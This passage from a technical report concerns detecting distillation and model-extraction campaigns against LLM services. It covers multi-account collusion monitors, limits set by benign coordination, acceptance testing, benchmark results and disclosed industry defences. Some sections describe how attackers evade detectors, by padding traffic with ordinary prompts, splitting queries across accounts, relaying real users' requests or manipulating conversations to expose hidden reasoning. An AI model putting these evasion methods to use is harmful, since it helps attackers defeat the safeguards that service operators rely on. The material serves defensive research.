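None of the three accused companies had responded publicly to the February allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. China's Commerce Ministry has said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation have "no factual or legal basis", according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Shen (2026) reported in July, in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, that some independent researchers doubted an earlier US claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, citing a lack of evidence. Outsiders can't check the logs behind any of these figures.

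NDTV Profit also describes a different tactic, the *relay*, in which the queries come from real users. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, passed the answers off as its own and probably trained on them. Moonshot declined to comment.

The table compares these campaigns with the largest one Anthropic has reported, using figures collected in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*.

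| Alleged activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Largest campaign, May to July | 151 million | 3,500 | 43,000 |
| Relay, over ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |

An account in the largest campaign would fill a window of 1,500 queries 28 times, and a simple count of queries would make it stand out. An average account in the February report would fill less than half a window. At the relay's rate of about six requests a day, an account would take almost nine months to fill a window.

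### Why testing one account at a time fails

Suppose attack queries score 0.1 standard deviations higher than benign ones on average. An operator then needs about 1,580 queries to catch 95% of attack windows at a 1% false positive rate, by the earlier calculation for pooled scores. An attacker who sends 1,650 queries from one account is therefore likely to be caught.

If the attacker sends 33 queries from each of 50 accounts, a threshold that flags 1% of benign accounts flags only 4% of the attacker's, or two of the 50. The 50 accounts' combined queries still contain the evidence, but the operator has to know which accounts to pool. Pooling everyone's queries would dilute the attack with benign traffic.

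Looking at the direction in which accounts deviate can help. Suppose the operator describes each account with 100 independent z-scores, one for each feature of its queries. For a benign account, the combined distance from the baseline is about 10, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The attacker's accounts have the same random variation plus a shift of 2 in one feature, which raises the distance only to 10.2, too small a change to make any single account stand out.

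Averaging the z-scores over 50 accounts cancels most of the random deviations. For benign accounts, the distance falls to about 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the attacker's accounts, the shared shift of 2 remains, so the distance is about 2.4, ten standard deviations higher. A monitor that can find groups of accounts with similar deviations can detect an attack that it could not detect from any single account.

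### Comparing pairs of accounts

Yao and colleagues used FDINet, their detector for image classifiers, to try to find groups of accounts controlled by one attacker. FDINet measures how far a query's activations lie from those of typical training images. They simulated a service with 100 clients that sent 50,000 queries each. One attacker controlled between 2 and 20 of these clients, called *colluders*, and used them all for the same attack.

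FDINet first filters out clients whose queries look benign. It then runs a t-test on each pair of remaining clients to compare their average distances from the typical images. If the p-value is above 0.05, meaning the test finds no clear difference, FDINet treats the two clients as colluders. It classified more than 91% of pairs correctly for each of the six attacks.

The 91% figure is hard to interpret because the formula is ambiguous. It may cover all 4,950 pairs among the 100 clients. The 20 colluders form only 190 of those pairs, so a rule that never reported collusion would score 96%. The formula may instead cover only pairs of colluders, in which case 91% is a detection rate and the false positive rate is missing.

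The design also suits large accounts better than small ones. A t-test on 50,000 queries can detect tiny differences, so it can tell unrelated clients apart. With only 33 queries per account, the test would miss most differences and wrongly flag many unrelated clients as colluders. FDINet had trouble separating two kinds of attack that used the same image collection, which suggests it detects queries from the same source rather than accounts with the same owner.

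### Finding accounts that deviate in the same direction

Khilar looked for whole groups instead of pairs, again using the WildChat log, and replaced 50 benign accounts in a week with 50 colluders. Together the colluders sent about 1,640 queries a week, but each sent as many as a typical user, so volume did not distinguish them from benign accounts. The main campaigns used prompts from public datasets, such as collections of maths problems.

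The strongest version of the monitor works as follows:

1. A small public sentence encoder turns each query x into a list of numbers, φ(x).
2. The monitor combines an account's queries into a fingerprint. Each entry is a sum of waves, ρ(ω) = Σ e^(−iω·φ(x)), where ω sets the wave's direction and length. Queries on similar topics fall at similar points of the wave and add up, while queries on scattered topics tend to cancel.
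3. It compares the fingerprint with traffic from the previous four weeks: y = Σ^(−½)(ρ − nμ)/√n. Here n is the account's number of queries, and μ and Σ^(−½) come from the average and covariance matrix for one benign query. As in the Mahalanobis distance, this corrects for entries that vary a lot or move together.
4. It subtracts the week's average from every account's y and calculates how closely each pair of accounts points in the same direction. This similarity is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The monitor ignores how far each account deviates and sets its similarity to itself to zero.
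5. It computes the main eigenvector of this table of similarities. The eigenvector gives each account a weight, and accounts that resemble other heavily weighted accounts get high weights themselves. The fewest accounts that carry half the total weight become the suspected group.
6. It scores the group and raises an alarm if the score is high compared with the suspected groups from past weeks. The score is high when the group's queries concentrate on a broad topic without being near-duplicates.

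Ignoring the size of the deviations in step 4 can change which accounts the monitor picks. Suppose fingerprints have only two entries. A student who asks only about chemistry has a deviation of (0, 9), while three colluders have deviations of (3, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0). A monitor that weighs accounts by the size of their deviations picks the student, because 9² = 81 is more than 3² + 2² + 1² = 14. If only direction counts, the monitor picks the three colluders, because they have similarities of 1 with each other and 0 with the student.

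An attacker can try to hide by padding every account's traffic with ordinary prompts. If this halves the colluders' deviations to (1.5, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), the deviations still point in the same direction.

### Results on 17 later weeks

The results below come from the 17 new weeks, not the earlier development weeks Khilar used to design the monitor. Keeping the two apart is a useful safeguard, because 74 of the 184 predictions Khilar wrote down during the study were wrong. The table gives the percentage of test windows in which each of two versions raised an alarm. In the attack rows, an alarm counts only if that version raised none on the same window without the campaign.

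| Traffic | Weighs accounts by size | Uses direction only |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign (target 1%) | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Maths problems from a dataset | 86 | 100 |
| The same, with half the prompts ordinary | 0 | 57 |
| Real prompts, chosen to be useful but hard to detect | 0 | 4 |
| Real prompts chosen at random | 0 | 0 |
| Benign users running a maths benchmark from ten accounts | 87 | 100 |
| Benign users running a maths benchmark from three accounts | 88 | 34 |

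The monitors detected simple dataset campaigns in 86–100% of weeks across different encoders and population sizes. The direction-only version detected padded campaigns in 50–96% of weeks. On the development weeks, monitors that evaluated each account separately detected at most 1% of campaigns.

An alarm identifies only some of the accounts in a campaign. When the size-based version raised an alarm on the development weeks, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but they were only 12–31% of all the colluders. An operator who banned them would leave most of the colluders active.

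### When colluders are a small share of accounts

In these tests, colluders made up 14–50% of the accounts in each window. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 colluders would make up 0.05% of accounts. Khilar found no detector that worked with an acceptable false positive rate when the share was 2.5% or lower. Even 24,000 fraudulent accounts would be less than 2.5% of the total on a service with more than 960,000 accounts.

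The size-based version failed because it picked the wrong accounts. As the colluders' share fell from 20% to 0.5%, its detection rate fell from 100% to zero. But when Khilar gave the scoring step the true list of colluders, their score was always above the threshold. The campaign was still distinctive, but larger populations contained benign groups that stood out more in the table of similarities.

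Checking up to 20 candidate groups instead of one found 93–100% of unpadded campaigns in populations of up to 10,000 accounts, but only with a threshold set from the test data, which a real operator can't do. With a threshold set from past data, the false positive rate was at best 5%. This version also caught no padded campaigns in the 17 later weeks.

Randomly splitting a large population of accounts into small groups doesn't help, because it separates the colluders. Every detector failed in all 352 tests in which each small group contained a single colluder. An operator could instead group accounts by something colluders are likely to share, such as the reseller or the type of subscription, though Khilar didn't test this.

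The method looks more useful when other evidence has exposed part of a campaign. Khilar started with 30% of the colluders and added the accounts whose deviations were most similar to theirs. This recovered 96–100% of the campaign in populations of up to 10,000 accounts. The test also assumed that the operator knew the campaign's size. An operator could find the starting group through shared payment methods or network addresses.

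### What the undetected campaigns gained

An attacker who avoids detection may have to send less useful queries. Khilar measured this by training a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, on the prompts and answers each campaign would have collected. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. Training on 3,000 queries from the simple dataset campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. Campaigns that escaped every detector raised it by at most 4.4 points, 42% of that gain.

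The escaping campaigns did worse because few prompts were both useful for maths and similar to what real users wrote. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model, two training runs and 400 test problems, so the escaping campaigns' gains amount to 4 to 18 problems. The answers also came from datasets and old logs instead of a live target.

Hiding the maths prompts among ordinary ones did not measurably reduce the gain for a model that already had the skill and only had to learn how to present its answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained 9.8 points from just 100 maths prompts, and about as much when half of the 100 were ordinary prompts. A competitor with a strong model of its own might be in this position for some abilities.

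Even when the alarm came in the first week, the attacker's small model could already have gained 8.8 points from that week's queries.

### The benign-coordination barrier

Ordinary users also act in groups, as when a class works on the same homework. A monitor that looks for unusual groups will therefore always find one, so the threshold has to be high enough that most benign groups stay below it. Khilar calls this threshold the *benign-coordination barrier*. For a false-alarm target of 1%, it is the score that the most distinctive benign group exceeds in only 1% of weeks. The monitor detects only campaigns that score above the barrier.

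The barrier depends entirely on the customers, so an operator can measure it without examples of attacks. It can also change over time. In the development weeks, the strongest shared direction among benign accounts was 1.14 times as strong as it was after Khilar shuffled the queries between accounts, and in the 17 later weeks it was 2.22 times as strong.

If a benign group sometimes behaves exactly like the campaign, no monitor of queries can get around the barrier. Khilar proves this in a *law-matching* proposition, where "law" means the probability distribution of a group's queries. It applies the same kind of reasoning as the total variation limit to groups of accounts:

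1. Suppose a benign group appears in a share π of weeks, independently of the other traffic, and its queries have the same distribution as the campaign's.
2. A week with this group then looks the same as a week with the campaign, so the chance of an alarm is the same in both. Call it t, the detection rate.
3. The benign group alone produces false alarms in a share πt of all weeks.
4. If the operator allows false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, πt can't be more than α. Therefore t ≤ α/π.

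If the benign group appears in 5% of weeks and the operator allows 1% false alarms, the detection rate is at most 1/5, or 20%. If the group appears every week, the limit is 1%. If it appears in 1% of weeks or fewer, the formula sets no limit.

A company choosing a model might run a benchmark by sending the same maths problems from ten accounts, and this kind of traffic set off the direction-only monitor every time. If such a test takes place in 5% of weeks, it causes false alarms in 5% of weeks. To reduce that to 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold until the monitor no longer flags four out of five benchmark runs, and it will then also miss four out of five extraction campaigns that send the same kind of traffic.

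Khilar concludes that the monitor detects a coordinated change of topic, not extraction itself. An alarm is a reason for someone to look at the accounts. The operator could also ask customers to register large benchmark runs in advance, which would add information that the queries don't contain.

Relays are probably the hardest case. The small supply of realistic and useful prompts limited Khilar's undetected campaigns, but a company with its own chatbot receives such prompts all day. If the traffic it forwards has the same distribution as other customers' traffic, the law-matching limit applies. A relay may still differ, for instance by mixing many people's conversations in one account or forwarding only the difficult requests. Khilar didn't simulate relays and considers this the most important experiment still to do.

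### What shared activation patterns could add

All of Khilar's results on chat traffic come from query embeddings, so they don't show how well the target model's activations would work. An operator could replace each embedding with a hidden state and keep the remaining steps.

Hidden states may be worth trying. Switching to another sentence encoder raised the detection rate for padded campaigns from 57% to 89% in the same 17 weeks, so the choice of representation matters. Hidden states might also reveal similarities that topic embeddings miss. If an attacker's accounts ask about unrelated subjects but always want the model to write out its reasoning in the same way, their queries may still shift the activations in a common direction.

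Comparing activations could also make benign groups stand out more. Customers who use the same app often share its system prompt, so activations from thousands of unrelated people could deviate in the same direction. The operator would have to compare accounts within each app, or subtract the app's average first.

Khilar ran a smaller simulation with the internal features of an image classifier. With 20 colluders among 100 accounts and no benign groups, tests based on where queries lay among these features caught every campaign. Adding about one tight group of ten benign accounts per window cut the detection rate to zero, because the benign groups were about three to six times as concentrated as the attacks. Tests based on how often the classifier was nearly undecided between two labels still caught 79–100% of campaigns at that level, but at most 12% when the benign coordination was twice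 as strong. For this classifier, tests based on its responses tolerated somewhat more benign coordination than tests based on its features.

The law-matching limit remains whatever the operator records, for the same reason that activations can't raise the total variation limit.

Activations are also a poor basis for cooperation between companies. The US agencies recommend comparing activity across providers because attackers split their traffic among several of them. But different models represent the same query with different numbers, so companies would need to compare something they have in common, such as the text of prompts, payment details or the timing of requests.

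## Testing the detector and acting on its alarms

An operator should put a detector through an acceptance test before its alarms affect any customers. The operator should write down the pass criteria in advance, such as a limit on false positives for each group of customers. A detector can look good because its test was easy, so each part of the test should rule out a different way that a poor detector could score well.

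| Part of the test | Misleading result it prevents |
|---|---|
| Later traffic that nobody used to design the detector | A false positive rate that holds only for the weeks the designers tuned it on |
| Several families of attack | One easy attack standing in for all of them |
| Attack queries at stated shares of each window | A high average that hides failures on diluted attacks |
| Separate figures for unusual but legitimate users | A low overall false positive rate that hides a high one in a few groups |
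| An attacker who knows the detector | A detection rate that lasts only until attackers adapt |

### Running the acceptance test

The operator first fixes every choice, including the layer, score, window size and threshold, then runs the detector once on traffic collected afterward. If the result is disappointing, the operator can change the detector but must test it on newer traffic. Otherwise, the operator could keep trying versions on the same traffic until a bad one passes by luck. If 20 useless versions each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

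The attack windows should come from the same later traffic. The tester takes a benign window, replaces a stated share of its queries with attack queries, and runs the detector on both versions. As in Khilar's tests, a detection counts only if the clean version raised no alarm. Otherwise false alarms would count as detections, which would favor CAP the most in the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

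Averages can hide the cases that matter most. In that comparison, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detected an average of 90.5% of windows across the five attack shares, but only 59% at the lowest share. Liu and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the mean detection rate and the share of benign windows that raise no alarm. The Mahalanobis distance scored 87% on this measure, only 8 points below MMD's 95%, although its false positive rate was nearly 50 times as high.

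The operator should also count false positives in the units it will act on, such as clients. Juuti and colleagues simulated benign clients who sent 6,000 queries each, and counted a false positive whenever PRADA raised an alarm within a chunk of 50 queries. At one threshold for traffic signs, 0.6% of chunks were false positives. Each client sent 120 chunks, so if the alarms fell at random, about half of clients would set off at least one.

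The test needs enough windows from each group of unusual users to calculate separate rates for developers running tests, people writing in rare languages, teams running benchmarks, and apps that forward many people's requests. A low overall rate can hide effects on particular groups. In an example unrelated to distillation, Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that a hidden restriction in its Claude Fable 5 model would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to WinBuzzer (2026), the affected users were often testing advanced capabilities or building infrastructure that depends on reliable responses. Some of the model's most demanding users therefore ran into a restriction that the average customer would never have noticed.

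### A benchmark with two very different attacks

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark from October 2026, shows how much a result can depend on the choice of attack. It covers six attacks and ten defences, and groups the defences by whether they act as queries arrive, as the model returns answers, or after the attacker has trained a copy. Each comparison keeps the models, the data and the number of queries the same as far as the methods allow.

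Three of the defences are query detectors: MMD, PRADA and SEAT. All three use text embeddings, not activations. The benchmark tests them on two attacks that send 1,000 queries each:

- SeqKD takes its queries from a fixed pool and trains a copy on the answers. About 80% of the pool consists of real prompts from a public chat log, and the rest comes from public collections of maths, science and general-knowledge questions.
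- QEDKS starts with three questions and expands them into 498 queries built from templates and 499 follow-up questions.

The researchers split each stream into 20 batches of 50 queries. They also used 20 benign batches, 16 to set the thresholds and four to measure false positives.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Benign batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
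| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

MMD's detection rate was 100% on QEDKS and 0% on SeqKD, so testing it on only one of these attacks would make it look either perfect or useless, and the 50% average describes neither result. The difference makes sense because templates and follow-up questions give QEDKS a distinctive mix of queries, while most SeqKD queries are prompts that real people wrote.

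The false positive rates are much less informative because they come from only four benign batches. PRADA's 25% rate means it flagged one batch. A detector that flagged none of the four could still have a true false positive rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence.

The batches are also short. When Liu and colleagues cut their windows to 100 queries, MMD caught only 1.2% of the windows in which 5% of the queries were attacks. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether MMD would miss SeqKD in a longer stream. With 1,500 queries, MMD might well detect the fifth of the pool that comes from question collections, unless the benign customers ask similar questions.

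An operator also cannot dismiss either attack as harmless. In the experiments on defences, which used two Qwen models, the copy trained by QEDKS answered 63.3% of test questions correctly and the SeqKD copy answered 57.6%. With two Llama models, the SeqKD copy scored 61.1% and the QEDKS copy 59.1%. These scores only crudely measure what the copies learned from the target. For SeqKD on the Llama models, increasing the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 barely changed the score, so the smaller model probably had most of these abilities already.

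Defences that alter the answers gave equally uneven results. One of them, ADS, lowered the accuracy of the QEDKS copy by 3.5 percentage points but slightly raised the accuracy of a copy trained by a third attack, SODA.

### What evasion costs an attacker

The detection rate alone is an incomplete score for an adaptive test, because an attacker can always avoid detection by sending no attack queries. The test should also measure how many extra queries the attacker needs to evade detection, or how much worse the copied model becomes.

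Suppose that, without a detector, an attacker needs 10,000 queries to build a copy that agrees with the target 80% of the time. To keep the chance of detection below 10%, the attacker has to either send 40,000 queries for the same agreement or settle for 70% agreement with 10,000 queries. The tester should report both the fourfold increase in queries and the 10-point drop in agreement.

Juuti and colleagues estimated the first kind of burden for an attacker who pads a stream to evade PRADA. The attacks in the table create images in different ways. The researchers devised T-RND and COLOR themselves.

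| Target | Attack | Attack queries | Extra queries needed | Extra queries per attack query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Papernot | 1,600 | 14,274 | 8.9 |
| Digits | T-RND | 1,600 | 4,764 | 3.0 |
| Digits | Tramèr | 10,000 | 79,980 | 8.0 |
| Traffic signs | Papernot | 6,680 | 41,160 | 6.2 |
| Traffic signs | T-RND | 6,680 | 19,986 | 3.0 |
| Traffic signs | Tramèr | 10,000 | 99,990 | 10.0 |
| Traffic signs | COLOR | 6,680 | 39,972 | 6.0 |

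These figures are lower bounds for this way of evading PRADA, because the researchers calculated how many extra queries the stream would need but did not create those queries. The extra queries would also make the account easier to detect with a monitor that only counts queries, which is a reason to test an operator's defences together.

But the table overstates the protection if the attacker has an easier way to evade the detector. PRADA missed an attack that sends unaltered public photographs, so an attacker who switches to those needs no padding. Testers should therefore judge a detector by the easiest successful evasion they can find, and a test with only one evasion strategy gives an upper limit on the effort required.

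The adaptive experiment by Liu and colleagues measured the other drawback, lost quality. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The experiment included a second adaptive attacker besides the one described earlier.

| Attacker | Windows detected at a 5% attack share | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the detector | 84% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
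| First adaptive version | 70% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Second adaptive version | 78% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the copy's advantage over guessing fell by about a third, from 26 points to 17. The attacker accepted this loss, and the detector still caught most windows. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one task with 50 windows per setting, so the drop from 84% to 70% is seven windows. Liu and colleagues expect that stronger attackers could do better, for example by choosing from a larger supply of queries.

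The benchmark's own adaptive attackers paraphrase or translate the answers after collecting them, so they don't test query detectors. But they illustrate the same scoring principle. Translating the answers into French and back weakened one hidden mark that would have identified the copy, but also lowered the copy's accuracy from 58% to 49%.

Real attackers can react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An operator should repeat the adaptive test after any large change to the model or the detector.

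### Do activations earn their cost?

An activation monitor could pass every part of the acceptance test and still be a poor investment, because a cheaper monitor might have passed too. The test therefore needs a control that studies often leave out. The operator runs three detectors on the same windows:

1. A detector that uses simple counts, such as queries per day, average prompt length and hours of activity.
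2. MMD on embeddings from a plain text encoder.
3. MMD on the target model's activations.

Each detector uses the same reference traffic, and the operator sets each threshold to give the same false positive rate on separate benign windows. Differences in detection then come from what each detector measures, not from how strict its threshold is.

The counts guard against crediting activations for results that something obvious, such as volume, could explain. Prompt length is a less obvious problem. If the attack prompts in a test are longer than the benign ones, activations may reflect that difference, and the detector may be doing little more than measuring length.

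The text encoder has to be a good one, since Liu and colleagues' detection rate at a 5% attack share ranged from 52% to 72% depending on the encoder. If activations reached 62% on the same traffic, they would appear to add 10 points over the worst encoder and lose 10 points to the best. An operator should try several encoders during the design stage and enter the best in the final test. (The October benchmark used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder with the 52% rate, for all its detectors.)

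The comparison should also show which windows each detector caught. Suppose that, out of 200 attack windows, the text detector catches 120, the activation detector catches 130, and 115 are caught by both. The activation detector catches 15 windows that the text detector misses, and misses five that the text detector catches. If the two detectors were equally good and the windows were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Windows from the same campaign aren't independent, so an operator should look for a similar advantage on several campaigns.

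Running both detectors would catch 135 windows. It could also nearly double the false positives, so the operator would have to make both thresholds stricter and measure again.

Even a real advantage of 10 windows in 200 may not be worth the storage, the privacy risk and a new baseline after every model update. Activations are most likely to prove worthwhile in the adaptive part of the test, because attackers can't practise on them as they can on a public text encoder. If adaptive attacks sharply reduce the text detector's performance but not the activation detector's, that would be a better reason to use activations than a small lead on ordinary attacks.

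### Matching the response to the evidence

An alarm is only weak evidence of extraction, so the operator should start with responses that do little damage if the alarm is false, and move to harsher ones only as other evidence accumulates.

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Harm if the customer is legitimate | What an appeal needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | One alarm | The operator keeps more of the customer's data for longer | A published limit on how long this lasts, since the customer may not know about it |
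| Review | Repeated alarms, or one extreme score | An employee reads private prompts | A record of who read what, and why |
| Limit the rate | Reviewers find systematic collection of answers and no ordinary explanation | The customer's app slows down or fails at busy times | Notice of the limit, and a quick way to explain the work |
| Verify the customer | Evidence beyond the queries, such as payment details shared with other suspicious accounts | Delay, and loss of access for people who can't prove who they are | Several accepted forms of proof, and a deadline for the operator's reply |
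| Refuse service | Strong evidence from several independent sources | The customer loses a product that may support a whole business | Reasons, preserved evidence, and a reviewer who took no part in the decision |

Acting too mildly also does harm, because an attacker whom the operator only watches keeps collecting answers. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, collecting 50,000 answers takes 50 days, which gives reviewers time to investigate. But an attacker with 50 accounts needs only one day, so the operator should apply a single limit to the combined queries of linked accounts.

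An unsupervised alarm alone should justify only monitoring and review, however high the anomaly score. Before taking stronger action, reviewers need information beyond the alarm, such as who pays for the account or whether its owner announced a benchmark.

Another possible response is to give a weaker answer. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, when Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. A legitimate customer still gets a usable answer and knows from the notice to complain.

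Hidden responses are harder to justify. If a system secretly returns random labels, as D-ADD does, a wrongly flagged customer acts on false answers without knowing it. Anthropic faced criticism for the hidden restriction in Fable 5 and apologized (quoted in Willison, 2026). It had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and release them quickly, whereas attackers can probe visible ones. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should know which safeguards exist and why.

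### What makes an appeal fair

A customer can't respond to a notice that says only that the account's activations lie far from the baseline. The notice should describe the conduct in ordinary terms, for example that the account sent 4,000 similar maths problems over two days and that several new accounts did the same. It can leave out the threshold and the exact features, which an attacker could use to practise evasion.

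The customer can then explain the traffic. A company might supply a benchmark plan, or an app developer might say that the requests come from thousands of people. The reviewer should compare the explanation with the queries and with similar customers' traffic, rather than just recheck the anomaly score.

The operator needs to save the evidence behind any restriction until the time for an appeal has passed, even if it normally deletes prompts sooner. If a contract forbids keeping the evidence that long, the operator should be slower to impose harsh measures. It should also let a business that may lose its service keep limited access during an appeal, unless the evidence of harm is very strong.

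The operator should publish how often appeals succeed. Anthropic issues reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act that cover enforcement actions and complaint handling for certain features of Claude.ai. The number of successful appeals is a poor estimate of the number of mistakes, however, because many wrongly restricted customers move to another provider instead of appealing.

### Defences disclosed in 2026

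Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before its final answer. This text is especially valuable for training a copy because it shows how the model reaches an answer.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three defences: controls on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and penalties for persistent abusers, including bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

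Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the controls on reasoning. Claude's interface returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks, which customers send back with their next message so the model can continue. Attackers had found they could make Claude reveal the reasoning by changing earlier parts of a conversation. The interface now checks that a block comes back with the conversation that produced it. If it doesn't, the customer gets an error or can choose to have the block removed. On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so an attacker can't simply move harvested conversations to a new account after a ban.

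This control doesn't need to identify attackers, so it has no alarm threshold. Some legitimate developers still have to adjust apps that shorten old conversations or change the model's tools midway. Anthropic first applied the check to accounts created from 31 August 2026, because distillation abuse was most concentrated among new accounts, and later extended it to all accounts on its newest models.

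The classifier has a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If this rate is per request, the classifier could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains why using two stages helps against jailbreaks. An earlier classifier had cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but it increased computing costs by 50%. In the newer design, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. More false positives are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything.

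Suppose the first stage flags 5% of a million legitimate requests, and the second wrongly confirms 1% of the flagged ones. The system then blocks 500 legitimate requests, or 0.05%, and runs the more compute-intensive classifier on only 5% of the traffic. But an attack succeeds if it gets past either stage. If each stage independently catches 95% of attacks, together they catch about 90%.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic also links signals across accounts, such as similar wording, payment methods and request timing. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts expensive. A customer blocked by mistake may be charged for a request that was never answered, so a successful appeal should include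 a refund.

These results are not evidence that an unsupervised baseline works. Anthropic trained its classifiers to recognise requests that try to make the model reveal its reasoning. An attacker who asks ordinary questions and saves the final answers makes no such request. The 90–99% figure counts extracted reasoning, so it doesn't show how much such an attacker still collects. It also reflects all the new measures together, so the classifiers' share of the improvement can't be worked out.

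OpenAI has also concentrated on attempts to recover hidden reasoning. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test with automated attackers that adapted to the defences. Their average success rate at recovering hidden reasoning was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. Testing against adaptive attackers is the right general approach, but this test measures whether they can obtain protected text, not whether a monitor can recognise them from their queries.

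### Using alarms to train supervised probes

The cheap probes that Kramár and colleagues trained to detect cyberattack requests show that activation monitoring is practical in a large service, and similar probes would suit the first stage of a two-stage system. To train one for extraction, an operator needs examples of extraction, and an unsupervised monitor could help to find them:

1. The monitor flags unusual windows.
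2. Reviewers sort them into confirmed attacks, harmless traffic and uncertain cases, using evidence beyond the anomaly score.
3. The operator trains a probe to separate the confirmed attacks from benign traffic, including the harmless windows that caused false alarms.
4. The probe screens new traffic, and a slower and more accurate classifier checks what it flags.
5. The unsupervised monitor keeps running, to look for attacks unlike those in the training data.

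Suppose reviewers examine 40 flagged windows and find eight attacks and 32 false alarms. The false alarms help train the probe to recognize unusual but harmless customers, which a random sample of ordinary traffic can't do.

Labeling queries is harder here than for cyberattacks, because a single extraction query may be innocent on its own. If attack queries make up 10% of a confirmed window and the operator labels the whole window as an attack, 90% of the query labels are wrong. Training the probe on averages over whole windows avoids this, but a window of 1,500 queries then provides only one training example, so the operator would need many confirmed windows, preferably from several campaigns.

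The operator should put all windows from a given campaign in either the probe's training data or its test data, not both. Otherwise the probe can appear to detect new attacks when it is only matching templates from its training data. Holding out each campaign in turn gives a better estimate of how the probe would handle the next one.

If reviewers read only the windows the monitor flags, the probe is never trained on attacks that look normal, and the operator never finds out how many there are. Reviewers should also read some randomly chosen unflagged windows. If they read 300 independent windows, would recognise an attack in any of them, and find none, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 1% of unflagged windows. On a service with a million unflagged windows, nearly 10,000 could still contain undetected attacks.
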